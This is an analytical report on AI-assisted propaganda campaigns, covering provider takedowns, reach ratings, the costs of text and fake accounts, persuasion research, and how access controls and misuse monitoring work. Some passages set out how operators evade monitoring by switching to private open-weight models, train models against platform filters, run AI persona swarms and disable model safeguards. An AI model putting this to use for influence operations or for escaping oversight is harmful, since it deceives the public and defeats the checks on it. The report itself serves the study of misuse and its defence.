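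Anthropic banned four more accounts that supplied Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles, and an employee of a state-owned outlet used it to write tickers and voiceovers for broadcast. These people already had editors and an audience, and Claude let each of them produce more. One of them told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified.

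The Iranian operation relied more on writing quality. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. Darren Linvill, who researches influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to produce publishable English a few years ago. The price of a model hardly matters at this volume, but editors may reject an article that is slightly clumsy.

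### How far the campaigns spread

Researchers often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Its six categories are based on how far a campaign's material has spread. The table combines the definitions with ratings by OpenAI, Anthropic and Recorded Future. It includes three operations from OpenAI's February 2026 report: comments defending a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader, articles in African news outlets attributed to an invented academic, and posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X.

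| Category | How far the material has spread | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese posts about data centres and tariffs (ChatGPT) |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | Malaysian election platform, French agency's fake news sites (both Claude) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Bangladeshi fake news (Claude), Rybar posts (ChatGPT), CopyCop routinely (probably Llama) |
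| 4 | Mainstream media | Iranian fake journalists, Argentine comments, African articles (all ChatGPT), Central African radio (Claude), CopyCop routinely |
| 5 | A public response from a prominent figure | Russian research centre in Latin America (ChatGPT), CopyCop on occasion |
| 6 | A policy response, or action such as violence | None of these |

Anthropic gave the Russian state media accounts no rating, and OpenAI gave none to the campaign against Takaichi.

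CopyCop ranks high on this table, but mostly not because of its small model. The rewritten articles mainly fill the sites so that they look like real outlets. The stories that spread use forged documents, deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers. The network prepares these separately, and friendly influencers promote them. Of 35 American sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, only six had carried such a story or been mentioned on social media. The French agency used a stronger model on a similar set of sites but had no comparable influencers, and it reached hardly anyone.

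The scale records where material appeared, which can differ a lot from how many people saw it, and none of its categories measures whether anyone changed their mind. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI put the Rybar operation in Category 3 because it saw no mainstream outlet pick up the posts. The African articles reached the low end of Category 4 because news sites printed them, though the operation's largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. The Iranian operation also reached Category 4, though its articles often drew few comments.

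Ratings can also rely on evidence that is later discredited. OpenAI placed a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3 in October 2024, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that these partnerships were probably fictional, as the French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers had shown. OpenAI also has some interest in making the operations it shuts down look important, although most of its ratings have been low.

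### What the providers cannot see

OpenAI and Anthropic found most of these cases by looking at how people used ChatGPT and Claude, so most would involve hosted models even if propagandists didn't prefer them.

Published cases can't show what share of campaigns use small private models, because exposure rates are unknown and may differ between hosted and local models. Suppose 100 operations use hosted models and 100 use local ones, and investigators expose half of the first group but only 5% of the second. The public record would then contain 50 hosted cases and five local ones, so local models would appear in one case out of 11 even though half of all operations use them. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish and says they are not typical misuse.

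The known cases involving locally run models came to light because the operators were careless. OpenAI learned about the DeepSeek and Qwen models because a user had ChatGPT polish the reports that mentioned them. If he had used Qwen instead, OpenAI would probably never have connected him with the campaign. Dougan talked about his models in public and let a camera film his script. An operator who kept quiet and whose model produced cleaner output would be much harder to find.

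Some operators move to another hosted model after a provider bans them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to the people behind one that OpenAI had shut down the year before. Anthropic found a Kenyan operator, who was generating political tweets in batches of 50, after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat activity on its own service. Neither company would see the activity of anyone who moved to Llama or Qwen instead, so these cases can't show which move is more common.

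Investigators who start from published material avoid part of this problem, since they can find fake sites whatever model wrote them. But to identify the model, they often depend on leftover text such as CopyCop's JSON notes, and models that follow instructions poorly leave more of it. This method may therefore overcount small models that follow instructions poorly and miss those that follow them well. The providers' own reports miss both kinds.

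Even a provider that catches an operation may see only a small part of it, and its model may be only one of the operators' sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed research institute whose promotional posts Russian operators wrote with ChatGPT. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. The operators had copied 34 of a sample of 36 from elsewhere on the internet, and some other texts looked like machine translations from a Slavic language. The Bangladeshi operator likewise wrote his image prompts with Claude but must have made the pictures with another tool, because Claude could not generate images.

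## Does cheaper text bring more influence?

Many of the exposed campaigns produced plenty of text but had hardly any readers, as critics of the warning expected. Since 2023, these critics have argued that writing was never the hard part of propaganda, so cheaper writing will not make propagandists much more influential.

### Readers are scarcer than text

In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and about a week later someone leaked it. Many experts expected a surge of scams and disinformation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Slightly weaker models had been free to download for years, yet the only documented malicious use they knew of was a research study. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations.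 They thought spam might be similar, because the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for it.

A simple product shows what the argument depends on:

minds changed = number of posts × readers per post × share of readers who change their minds

Cheaper text directly increases only the number of posts. If people's reading time is fixed, ten times as many posts could get a tenth as many readers each, leaving the total number of reads unchanged.

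Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that most extra misinformation would go unread, because the small minority of people who seek it out can already find more than they could ever read. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon accepts that AI has since become very persuasive, but argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

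The warning depends partly on two premises, that the cost of text limits campaigns and that more text does more harm. If these critics are right, both are false for propaganda, and the size of the model would hardly matter.

### What happened after the leak

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use stayed conspicuously absent for a few months after the leak. Reports did appear. That spring, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's refusal messages, and in September the Russian site DCWeekly began using an OpenAI model, but both cases involved hosted models unrelated to the leak. The clearest public evidence of propagandists running a later Llama model themselves came in 2025, in the CopyCop case.

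Open-weight models have since appeared in more ambitious campaigns. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation of agents that open and run fake accounts, found that the operators used downloadable Chinese models. In most cases, they had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating such accounts.

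Propagandists clearly do use language models, including ones they run themselves. But whether they use them was a poor test of Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument, because a propagandist may adopt a model to save work and still reach no more people than before. A lack of reports would also have proved little, since investigators can't see what people do with a private model. Narayanan and Kapoor also asked for better evidence: audits of misuse from companies that host models, and figures from social media platforms on how much AI-generated misinformation they carry. The platforms' figures would show how common the material is, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

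### Six tweets from one prompt

An operator linked to Rybar, the pro-Russian network, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

The same model wrote two tweets from the same prompt, and one got about 2,600 times as many views as the other. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than AI having written the tweets. Followers alone don't explain the whole gap, because the popular tweet got about one view for every four followers and the unpopular one about one for every 15. This was not an experiment, and the tweets differed in wording as well as in who posted them.

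If one account posts more, the same few people see the extra posts. At 57 views each, about 2,600 posts would match the popular tweet's view count, and GPT-6 Luna could write them for 13 cents. But to reach as many different people, the propagandist would need thousands of accounts, each with its own followers. The Chinese police unit that claimed 50,000 posts on 200 platforms had a great many accounts, and almost nobody responded.

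A few well-distributed stories can do much better. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University describe their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and spreads them through social media influencers. They followed 11 stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had supposedly bought. Each story contained a word that people had rarely used in posts about him, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers estimated each story's share of the conversation by counting the posts on X that mentioned both Zelenskyy and that word, before and after the story appeared. In the week after its appearance, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about him.

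One person could write 11 stories in a few days without AI, so easily generated text can't explain this success. The 8% may also overstate Storm-1516's usual success, because the researchers chose well-documented stories and because people who mock or debunk a story also use its keyword. Linvill thinks the campaign aims to change what people talk about, which can influence politicians who mistake the talk for public opinion. If so, counting how many people changed their minds misses part of the effect, but the campaign still needs someone with an audience to start the conversation.

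### What a fake account costs

A propagandist without an audience can still buy accounts. Most platforms text a code to check that a new account belongs to a real phone, and dealers sell access to throwaway numbers that can receive it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) studied this market using a year of prices from four dealers. The table combines the average prices in Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* with the late-2026 cost of a 40-token post.

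| Platform | Price of one verification | Posts from GPT-6 Luna for the same money | Posts from Claude Fable 5.1 for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 | 1,600 | 16 |
| X or Instagram | $0.10 | 2,000 | 20 |
| TikTok or LinkedIn | $0.11 | 2,200 | 22 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | 17,800 | 178 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | 20,400 | 204 |

How much a cheaper model saves depends on how long the accounts last. If an account costs A and publishes n posts before the platform removes it, then

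cost per post = A / n + inference cost

In the campaign defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina, the operators' instructions told each fake account to post 20 times a day. If X removed such an account after one day, each post would cost half a cent for the account's verification and a two-hundredth of a cent for text from Luna. A model ten times cheaper than Luna would then cut the total by less than 1%. Luna's text would cost as much as the verification only if the account survived for 100 days, and accounts often don't last that long. According to the Chinese user's report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

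Both prices are still tiny. X recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts, and verifying that many would cost about $20,000 at the average price. In *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (The Star, 2025), Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calls the costs "absolutely trivial". Critics of the warning therefore can't point to the price of registering an account as a barrier. Accounts that people follow are still scarce, but the researchers' public price index, the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, has so far concentrated on verifications.

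Keeping accounts active costs more than registering them. According to Anton Dek, quoted by the University of Cambridge, some platforms ban an internet address after a failed registration, and the better verifications come from physical SIM cards in large banks of phones. Dek's team also found that prices rose in the month before national elections, which suggests some campaigns compete for accounts.

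Platforms also block or delete many fake accounts. *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's US business removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and stopped nearly 65 million spam accounts from being created. These numbers show how hard people are trying to create fakes, but nobody knows how many TikTok missed. In a 2024 test by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies propaganda, X removed half of the fake accounts the researchers had identified, which they called good progress.

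### Getting past the filters

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* that cheap text could still bring more influence if it let more posts past the platforms' defences. As with spam, varied wording leaves less repeated text for filters to match. Lambert expects this to hurt smaller platforms that judge posts mainly by their content the most. He also points out that a lot of moderation relies on internet addresses, accounts and users' behaviour, which new wording does not disguise.

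A propagandist can use a hosted model to vary his wording, because a request to rephrase a message looks like ordinary editing. A private model would help him more for training against a particular filter. He could post its drafts, see which ones the filter let through, and adjust the model's weights to produce more like them. Some hosted services also let customers train models, but the provider could inspect the training data.

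Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, reports that Russian and Chinese accounts on X have shifted towards behaving more like people rather than posting more. This fits Lambert's point about moderation, since an account that behaves like a person is harder to catch than one that only writes like one. But the company identified the accounts with its own machine learning models, so the trend could partly reflect which accounts those models detect.

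### Swarms of AI personas

A more serious challenge to the critics is that AI could build the audience that fake accounts lack. In an AI swarm, agents run many invented personas, each with a memory and a consistent life story, and coordinate what they do. A persona might join a group about fishing or local schools, avoid politics for weeks, and gain some followers. When it then raises a political subject, other personas can reply and share, which makes the post look popular to readers and to the software that selects what they see. The agents can also compare the responses and repeat what works.

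If this succeeded, cheap text would increase the number of readers per post as well as the number of posts. It might also persuade people because readers may take agreement among 50 apparent neighbours as evidence of what their community thinks.

Propagandists have a stronger reason to use cheap private models for swarms than for ordinary posting. If 1,000 personas each made 20 posts or replies a day for 90 days, they would produce 1.8 million in all. At the earlier estimate of 20 steps per post, the rereading alone would cost about $90,000 with Fable 5.1, $3,600 with Luna and $1,000 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The provider of a hosted model could also notice a thousand personas with similar instructions and shut them down at once, though the dating-app studio's 4,700 Claude personas show that this may take a while. A swarm on a private model avoids that risk. But its model has to stay in character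 and operate software for months, and small models may be too unreliable for that.

DiResta distinguishes between production, persuasion and power. AI has clearly changed the production of posts and other campaign material. DiResta mentions Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. There is much less evidence of power, and nobody has shown that a swarm built a real following. But agent-run campaigns appeared only in 2026, and these crude early attempts are weak evidence of what better agents will achieve.

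### Persuading people who did not agree to listen

Narayanan and Kapoor thought the biggest threat for both disinformation and fraud was probably a model's ability to hold a personal conversation. Later experiments confirmed that AI is very persuasive in conversation, but the participants had agreed to talk to it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion in a chatbot that people used over eight weeks. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third group also had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

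Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Part of the gap may come from exposure, because the covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject. The comparison shows how little a persuasive model achieves if the subject rarely comes up, but not whether covert argument is weaker than open argument when people hear both. A propagandist has even fewer chances to persuade than the researchers, who controlled the chatbot.

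Election campaigns have had similar trouble starting conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterms that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters texted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because many things affect an election and the result concerns advertisements rather than conversations.

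A campaign can pay to reach people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps in persuading a voter, who has to receive the message and then accept it. Simon reports the paper's cost estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional methods.

Little of that money needs to be spent on text. Suppose a conversation changes one mind in 20 and each persuaded voter costs $60, so each conversation costs $3. If the model writes ten replies of 390 tokens and reads 2,500 tokens before each, the text costs about 45 cents with Fable 5.1 and less than half a cent with Luna. Switching to Luna would lower the cost per persuaded voter only if Luna were at least 85% as persuasive as Fable. In the 2025 conversation experiments, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had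 well under 85% of GPT-4o's effect. A campaign that has paid for someone's attention therefore has good reason to use the more persuasive model, as does a scammer who has already found promising victims.

The cost rises again if the effect has to last until election day. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A campaign could talk to people just before they vote or more than once, but either way it has to get their attention at the right time.

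### Harm that needs no persuasion

The argument about scarce readers doesn't apply to people who can't ignore what they receive. Suppose a government agency has to read every comment on a proposed rule, and someone sends it 90,000 different comments of 300 tokens each. Luna could write them for about $16 and Fable for about $1,600, assuming 300 tokens of instructions per comment. If officials earn $30 an hour and spend a minute on each comment, reading them all costs $45,000. Even if the comments convince no one, they use up time that officials would have spent on real ones.

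By early 2023, machine-written submissions had overwhelmed a science fiction magazine and a question-and-answer site. Narayanan and Kapoor call this non-malicious misuse, because the people responsible wanted to save time or make money. This kind of misuse doesn't depend on open-weight models, since the provider of a hosted model has no good reason to block a request for a short story. Even the price difference between Luna and Fable may not matter much to someone who sends only a few dozen stories.

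Harassment is different because a hosted model may refuse to help. In the reports OpenAI examined, the Chinese user described flooding conversations critical of the Communist Party with irrelevant posts. According to the reports, operators also sent abusive replies to the dissident Hui Bo, provoked him into replying, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They claimed that X restricted his account as a result, but OpenAI did not confirm that the complaints were the cause. If they were, the operators silenced a critic without persuading any reader, and a private model that never refuses could help them do it again.

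Propagandists can also write text meant to be read by software. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created for Israel's government. In just over a week, the institute put out more than 100 reports, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. A search engine can process all of them even if no person opens the site. Generating 100 reports of 4,000 tokens each would cost about $20 with Fable and 20 cents with Luna, so even the more expensive model is affordable.

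Some of this material reaches people through AI assistants. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that chatbots occasionally link to websites and posts from foreign influence operations. In October 2026 a Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An assistant's answer can make a false story more credible than a post from an unknown account would. But this case involved one video rather than a large volume of generated text, and nobody has measured how much volume helps a false claim get into an assistant's answers.

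## What can a developer control while the model stays on its own servers?

Machine learning researchers who warn about text that is cheap to generate usually recommend controlling access to a model and monitoring its use. A developer can do both while the model stays on its own servers, and these controls have caught many propagandists. Whether the controls discourage propagandists depends mostly on what else they could use, and small open-weight models are now an easy alternative.

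### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to write fake news, spam and phishing emails. It published two larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. This approach, known as staged release, gave researchers time to look for misuse before each larger version came out.

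Staged release relies on smaller models being safer. That assumption is less reasonable than it was in 2019 because compression and better training have weakened the link between size and ability. Cui and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student model, only twice the size of the full GPT-2, came close to GPT-5-Chat in a judge model's ratings. Staged release also ends with the weights in public, and the developer can no longer set conditions after that.

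OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and let people use it through an API. Musser recounts that early users had to join a waiting list and describe their plans before OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI dropped the waiting list after about 18 months, and the one for its image generator DALL·E 2 after only five months. With less screening of new users, it had to rely more on monitoring existing ones.

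In 2022 Toby Shevlane named this general approach structured access. The developer lets people use a model under conditions it sets and can enforce, without giving them the weights. Shevlane argued that the developer must restrict what people do with the model and also stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Distillation threatens this second aim, because someone who trains a good student model on the original model's replies has a partial copy they can use without the developer's conditions.

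Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that publishing a model doesn't by itself make it accessible. To run Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open-weight models at the time, people needed at least eight data-centre chips costing about $25,000 each. A distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model ran on a personal computer. Compressing a model can therefore affect an ordinary user's access as much as the decision to publish it.

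### What each control does

| Control | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Tie an account to a real person or company, so a banned user can't easily return | People use stolen or borrowed identities |
| Regional limits | Refuse users in certain countries | Users can disguise their location |
| Rate limits | Cap how much one account can generate in a given time | An operator can spread the work over many accounts |
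| Usage rules | Set out what users may not do, and give the developer grounds to close accounts | They do little unless the developer enforces them |
| Automated monitoring | Searches requests and account records for signs of misuse | Propaganda often looks like ordinary writing |
| Bans | Cut off an account or a whole organisation | The operator may open a new account |
| Sharing indicators | Tells platforms and other developers which accounts, websites and network addresses belong to an operation | The provider has to trace them first |

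Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. In Musser's terms, this lowers the usable-output rate, p, because the operator can't post a refusal.

Solaiman and colleagues suggest that the cost of generating large volumes of text may deter malicious users. That was more plausible in early 2025 than it is now. At late-2026 prices, GPT-6 Luna can write 10 million short posts for about $500.

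Automated monitoring is difficult because misuse is rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from a propagandist, and the software flags 1% of those requests and 0.01% of all others. Out of 10 million requests, 100 come from propagandists, and the software flags one of them along with about 1,000 innocent requests. A company could not close accounts on that basis, so investigators look for patterns across many requests and accounts. Monitoring also requires the company to keep and examine what customers write, and Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance and the exposure of private data among the drawbacks.

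### The controls in practice

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes nine influence operations and shows which controls helped the company find them. Three of the user accounts belonged to people working in or for Iranian state propaganda institutions. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but they got around this by disguising their location and registering with foreign phone numbers. Anthropic identified them from their conversations, in which they repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Some of their documents also carried official branding.

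These operators used Claude for campaign plans, manuals, invented personas and databases of people to target. A social media company would never have seen most of that material. The main advantage of monitoring at this stage is that a model's provider can sometimes catch an operation before it has published anything. The provider can't see what happens to the material after it leaves its service, so Anthropic relied on public research and data from other companies to find out.

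Outside evidence can also start an investigation. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about the man writing radio scripts in the Central African Republic. In another case, investigators noticed that sites run by LKM, the French agency behind about 70 fake news sites, had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared a hosting setup, which led back to one Claude account.

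The dating-app fraud was hard to detect from its conversations, but most of its accounts came through reseller networks. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts by looking for signs of account abuse, regardless of what the users write. Checks on who is using the model can therefore catch people whose requests look harmless.

After a ban, Anthropic usually trains its detection systems on what it has learned. The Bangladeshi operator had already rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic expects him to try again and has built detectors for the way his software behaves. It also shared details of most of the operations with platforms, researchers or other AI companies.

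### What getting caught costs a propagandist

Musser's cost model can include monitoring by adding two quantities. The detection rate, λ, is the chance per output that the provider notices misuse and acts on it. The penalty, P, is the operator's cost of resuming after a ban. Musser assumes this takes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, at an average cost of $6.84.

To get n usable posts, the operator generates n/p drafts, and the provider can notice any of them, including the bad ones. Musser draws the number of detections from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events that happen independently of each other. Its average is λn/p, so monitoring adds λP to the average cost of each draft:

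cost per usable post = ( w/(αL) + IC + λP ) / p

As before, w/(αL) is the reviewer's pay per draft and IC is the inference cost. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a draft costs 7.1 cents before monitoring, and nearly all of that is wages.

If λ is 0.1%, the provider catches the operator once per 1,000 drafts, or about once in 11 hours of reviewing. That adds 0.7 cents to each draft. At 1% it adds 6.8 cents and nearly doubles the cost. At 10% it adds 68 cents, far more than the 36 cents it costs to write a post by hand. Musser finds that monitoring makes little difference below about 0.1% and raises costs noticeably between 0.1% and 1%. Somewhere between 1% and 10%, he finds, the operator stops using the model.

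The point at which he gives up depends on his alternatives. If his only alternative is to have people write the posts, and p is 0.75, Musser estimates that point at 4% on average, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 12%. Using only the midpoint values gives about 3%. At 4%, a reviewer would work through 25 drafts in about 17 minutes and then spend an average of 75 minutes regaining access.

Nobody has published real detection rates, but the LKM case allows a rough guess. One account produced at least 8,913 articles before Anthropic removed it. If each article counts as one output, that is one detection in about 9,000, or 0.011%, well below the level where Musser's operator would notice the cost. The rate in other cases could be higher or lower, because these reports leave out operations that nobody catches and most of those that providers stop after a few requests.

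The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Doubling a campaign's size could more than double its risk when investigators look for patterns across accounts, because a small campaign may never attract attention while a large one may lose all its accounts at once.

Musser's penalty may be much too low for an operation like LKM's, because sharing indicators can cost an operator far more than a ban. LKM had about 70 websites, 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 accounts that posted comments. Replacing them all would cost about $730, at $10 for each web address and 10 cents for each account verification. If the operator is detected once every 9,000 drafts, a ban alone adds less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each draft, while a ban followed by the loss of the whole network adds about 8 cents, which is more than the original cost of the draft.

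Even rare detection can therefore matter, provided the platforms act on what the provider tells them. The $730 figure also excludes followers, search rankings and clients, which are harder to replace than web addresses.

### When the propagandist can switch

These results change when the operator can download another model. Musser compares a hosted model with usable-output rate p₁ and an open-weight model with a lower rate, p₂. If both cost the same to run, the operator stays with the hosted model only while

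P × λ < ( w/(αL) + IC ) × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

The left side is the cost of monitoring per draft. The right side is the cost of making and checking a draft, multiplied by how much better the hosted model is. If p is 0.75 for the hosted model and 0.70 for the open one, the right side is about half a cent at the midpoints, so the operator switches to the open model once λ passes about 0.07%. When the only alternative was writing by hand, the chance of monitoring catching each draft had to be roughly 40 times as high before the operator would switch.

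The table applies the same formula to better and worse open models. The last column gives the most that monitoring can add to the cost of 10 million posts before the operator switches to the open model.

| Fallback | Detection rate at which he switches | Drafts per detection at that rate | Most that monitoring can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 3.0% | 34 | $2.7 million |
| Open model, p = 0.50 | 0.52% | 190 | $472,000 |
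| Open model, p = 0.60 | 0.26% | 390 | $236,000 |
| Open model, p = 0.70 | 0.07% | 1,350 | $67,000 |
| Open model, p = 0.74 | 0.014% | 7,150 | $13,000 |

Musser gives a much higher average cap for the model with p = 0.70, $740,000 (95% interval $44,000 to $3.0 million), but that figure doesn't seem to follow from the paper's own formula. By that formula, a usable post costs 9.4 cents with the hosted model and 10.1 cents with the open one, a difference of $67,000 over 10 million posts. Musser also says that an open model 90% as good as the hosted one would keep the cap below $250,000. The model with p = 0.70 is 93% as good, so its cap should be lower still. The open model would remove almost three-quarters of monitoring's possible effect even if the cap were $740,000, and more than 97% if it were $67,000.

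The provider can't raise this cap by detecting more misuse or by making each detection more expensive for the operator. Either change makes him switch to the open model sooner, but his added cost never exceeds the difference in cost between the two models. Training the hosted model to refuse more requests has a similar limit. If refusals bring its p below 0.70, the operator prefers the open model even without monitoring.

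Switching also has an upfront cost, because someone has to set up the open model and perhaps improve it. Musser imagines a propagandist who spends $600 on fine-tuning to bring an open model up to the level of a hosted one at p = 0.85. The paper gives two break-even points for this spending, about 250,000 outputs in one place and about 130,000 in another (95% interval 38,000 to 420,000). The two scenarios assume detection rates of 0.09% and 0.1%, which are too close to explain the gap. The midpoint values give about 75,000 outputs.

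All three figures are much smaller than the 5 million tweets in Twitter's data on Russia. They are also far below the 12 million drafts (about 9 million usable posts at p = 0.75) that a propagandist would have to generate to recover $600 if the only saving were the price of GPT-6 Luna. So for a propagandist with a reviewer, avoiding monitoring is a much better reason to run a private model than saving on inference.

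A campaign without a reviewer has an even stronger reason to use a downloadable model. A draft from Luna costs about 0.005 cents. At a detection rate of 0.1%, Musser's average penalty adds 0.7 cents per draft, well over 100 times the price of the text. Even if software could replace a banned account for 10 cents, monitoring would add twice the price of the text. This fits the New York Times's finding that agent-run campaigns from Iran and China used downloadable models, though those operators may have had other reasons.

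Many propagandists don't behave as the formula assumes. If each of the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts took the 75 minutes Musser assumes, he spent about 36 hours on them to get text that a laptop could have generated in two. Musser allows for such behavior. Monitoring can cost people more than the cap if they stick with a familiar tool, and a few refusals or a quick ban might persuade some of them to stop using language models.

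### Why small open models weaken every control

All the controls in the first table depend on the user going through the developer's servers. A propagandist with the weights on his own machine has no account to verify or ban. He can work from any country, and only his hardware limits how much he generates. A licence may still set usage rules, but the developer can't see whether he follows them. No one has records of his requests, so there is nothing to search for patterns or to share with a platform.

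Publishing the weights takes a model of any size out of the developer's control, but running a large one usually still requires someone else's hardware. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish local hosting, on a user's own machine, from renting computers in the cloud or paying a company to run the model. A propagandist who can't spend $200,000 on chips has to use one of the last two, so a cloud company has his payment details and can close his account, even if it never reads what he generates. If the model is small enough to run on a laptop, he doesn't need that company.

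Compression also raises p, the share of usable outputs, for an operator running a model on a private machine. In Musser's formula, if the open model's p rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the most that monitoring can cost the operator falls from $236,000 to $67,000. The hosted provider could therefore lose most of its influence over the operator even if its own service stays the same.

A provider can keep some of that influence by offering a much better model. This works best for tasks where small models are still weak, such as long conversations or running accounts over many steps. There may be hardly any gap left for short posts, since a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2024 was already about as persuasive as the best hosted ones.

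### Limits on distillation

Structured access is also supposed to stop people from copying the model. Developers try to do this by using contracts, detecting suspicious accounts, and holding back part of what the model writes.

The contracts generally forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing one. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that developers have mostly not enforced this rule. Before the recent disputes with Chinese companies, he knew of only one prominent case of a developer restricting a company's accounts. Breaking the rule is common. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in court that the company had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology.

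Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort requests into types, to look for attempts to extract Claude's abilities. It also examines account records for links to reseller networks and tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation so it can act against them together. It may ask suspicious users to prove their identity and bans those who don't.

The third method is to hide the model's reasoning. Seeing how the teacher reached an answer, as well as the answer itself, helps someone train a student. Claude therefore returns only a summary of its reasoning. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, says that companies typically hide the full reasoning in this way. It adds that copying is hard to detect because each technique used to copy a model also has innocent uses.

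### The accusations against Chinese developers

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of illicit distillation. It gave these figures for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
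| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) recounts that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). These figures don't show how fast the practice grew, because they cover different periods and Anthropic's detection may have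 improved.

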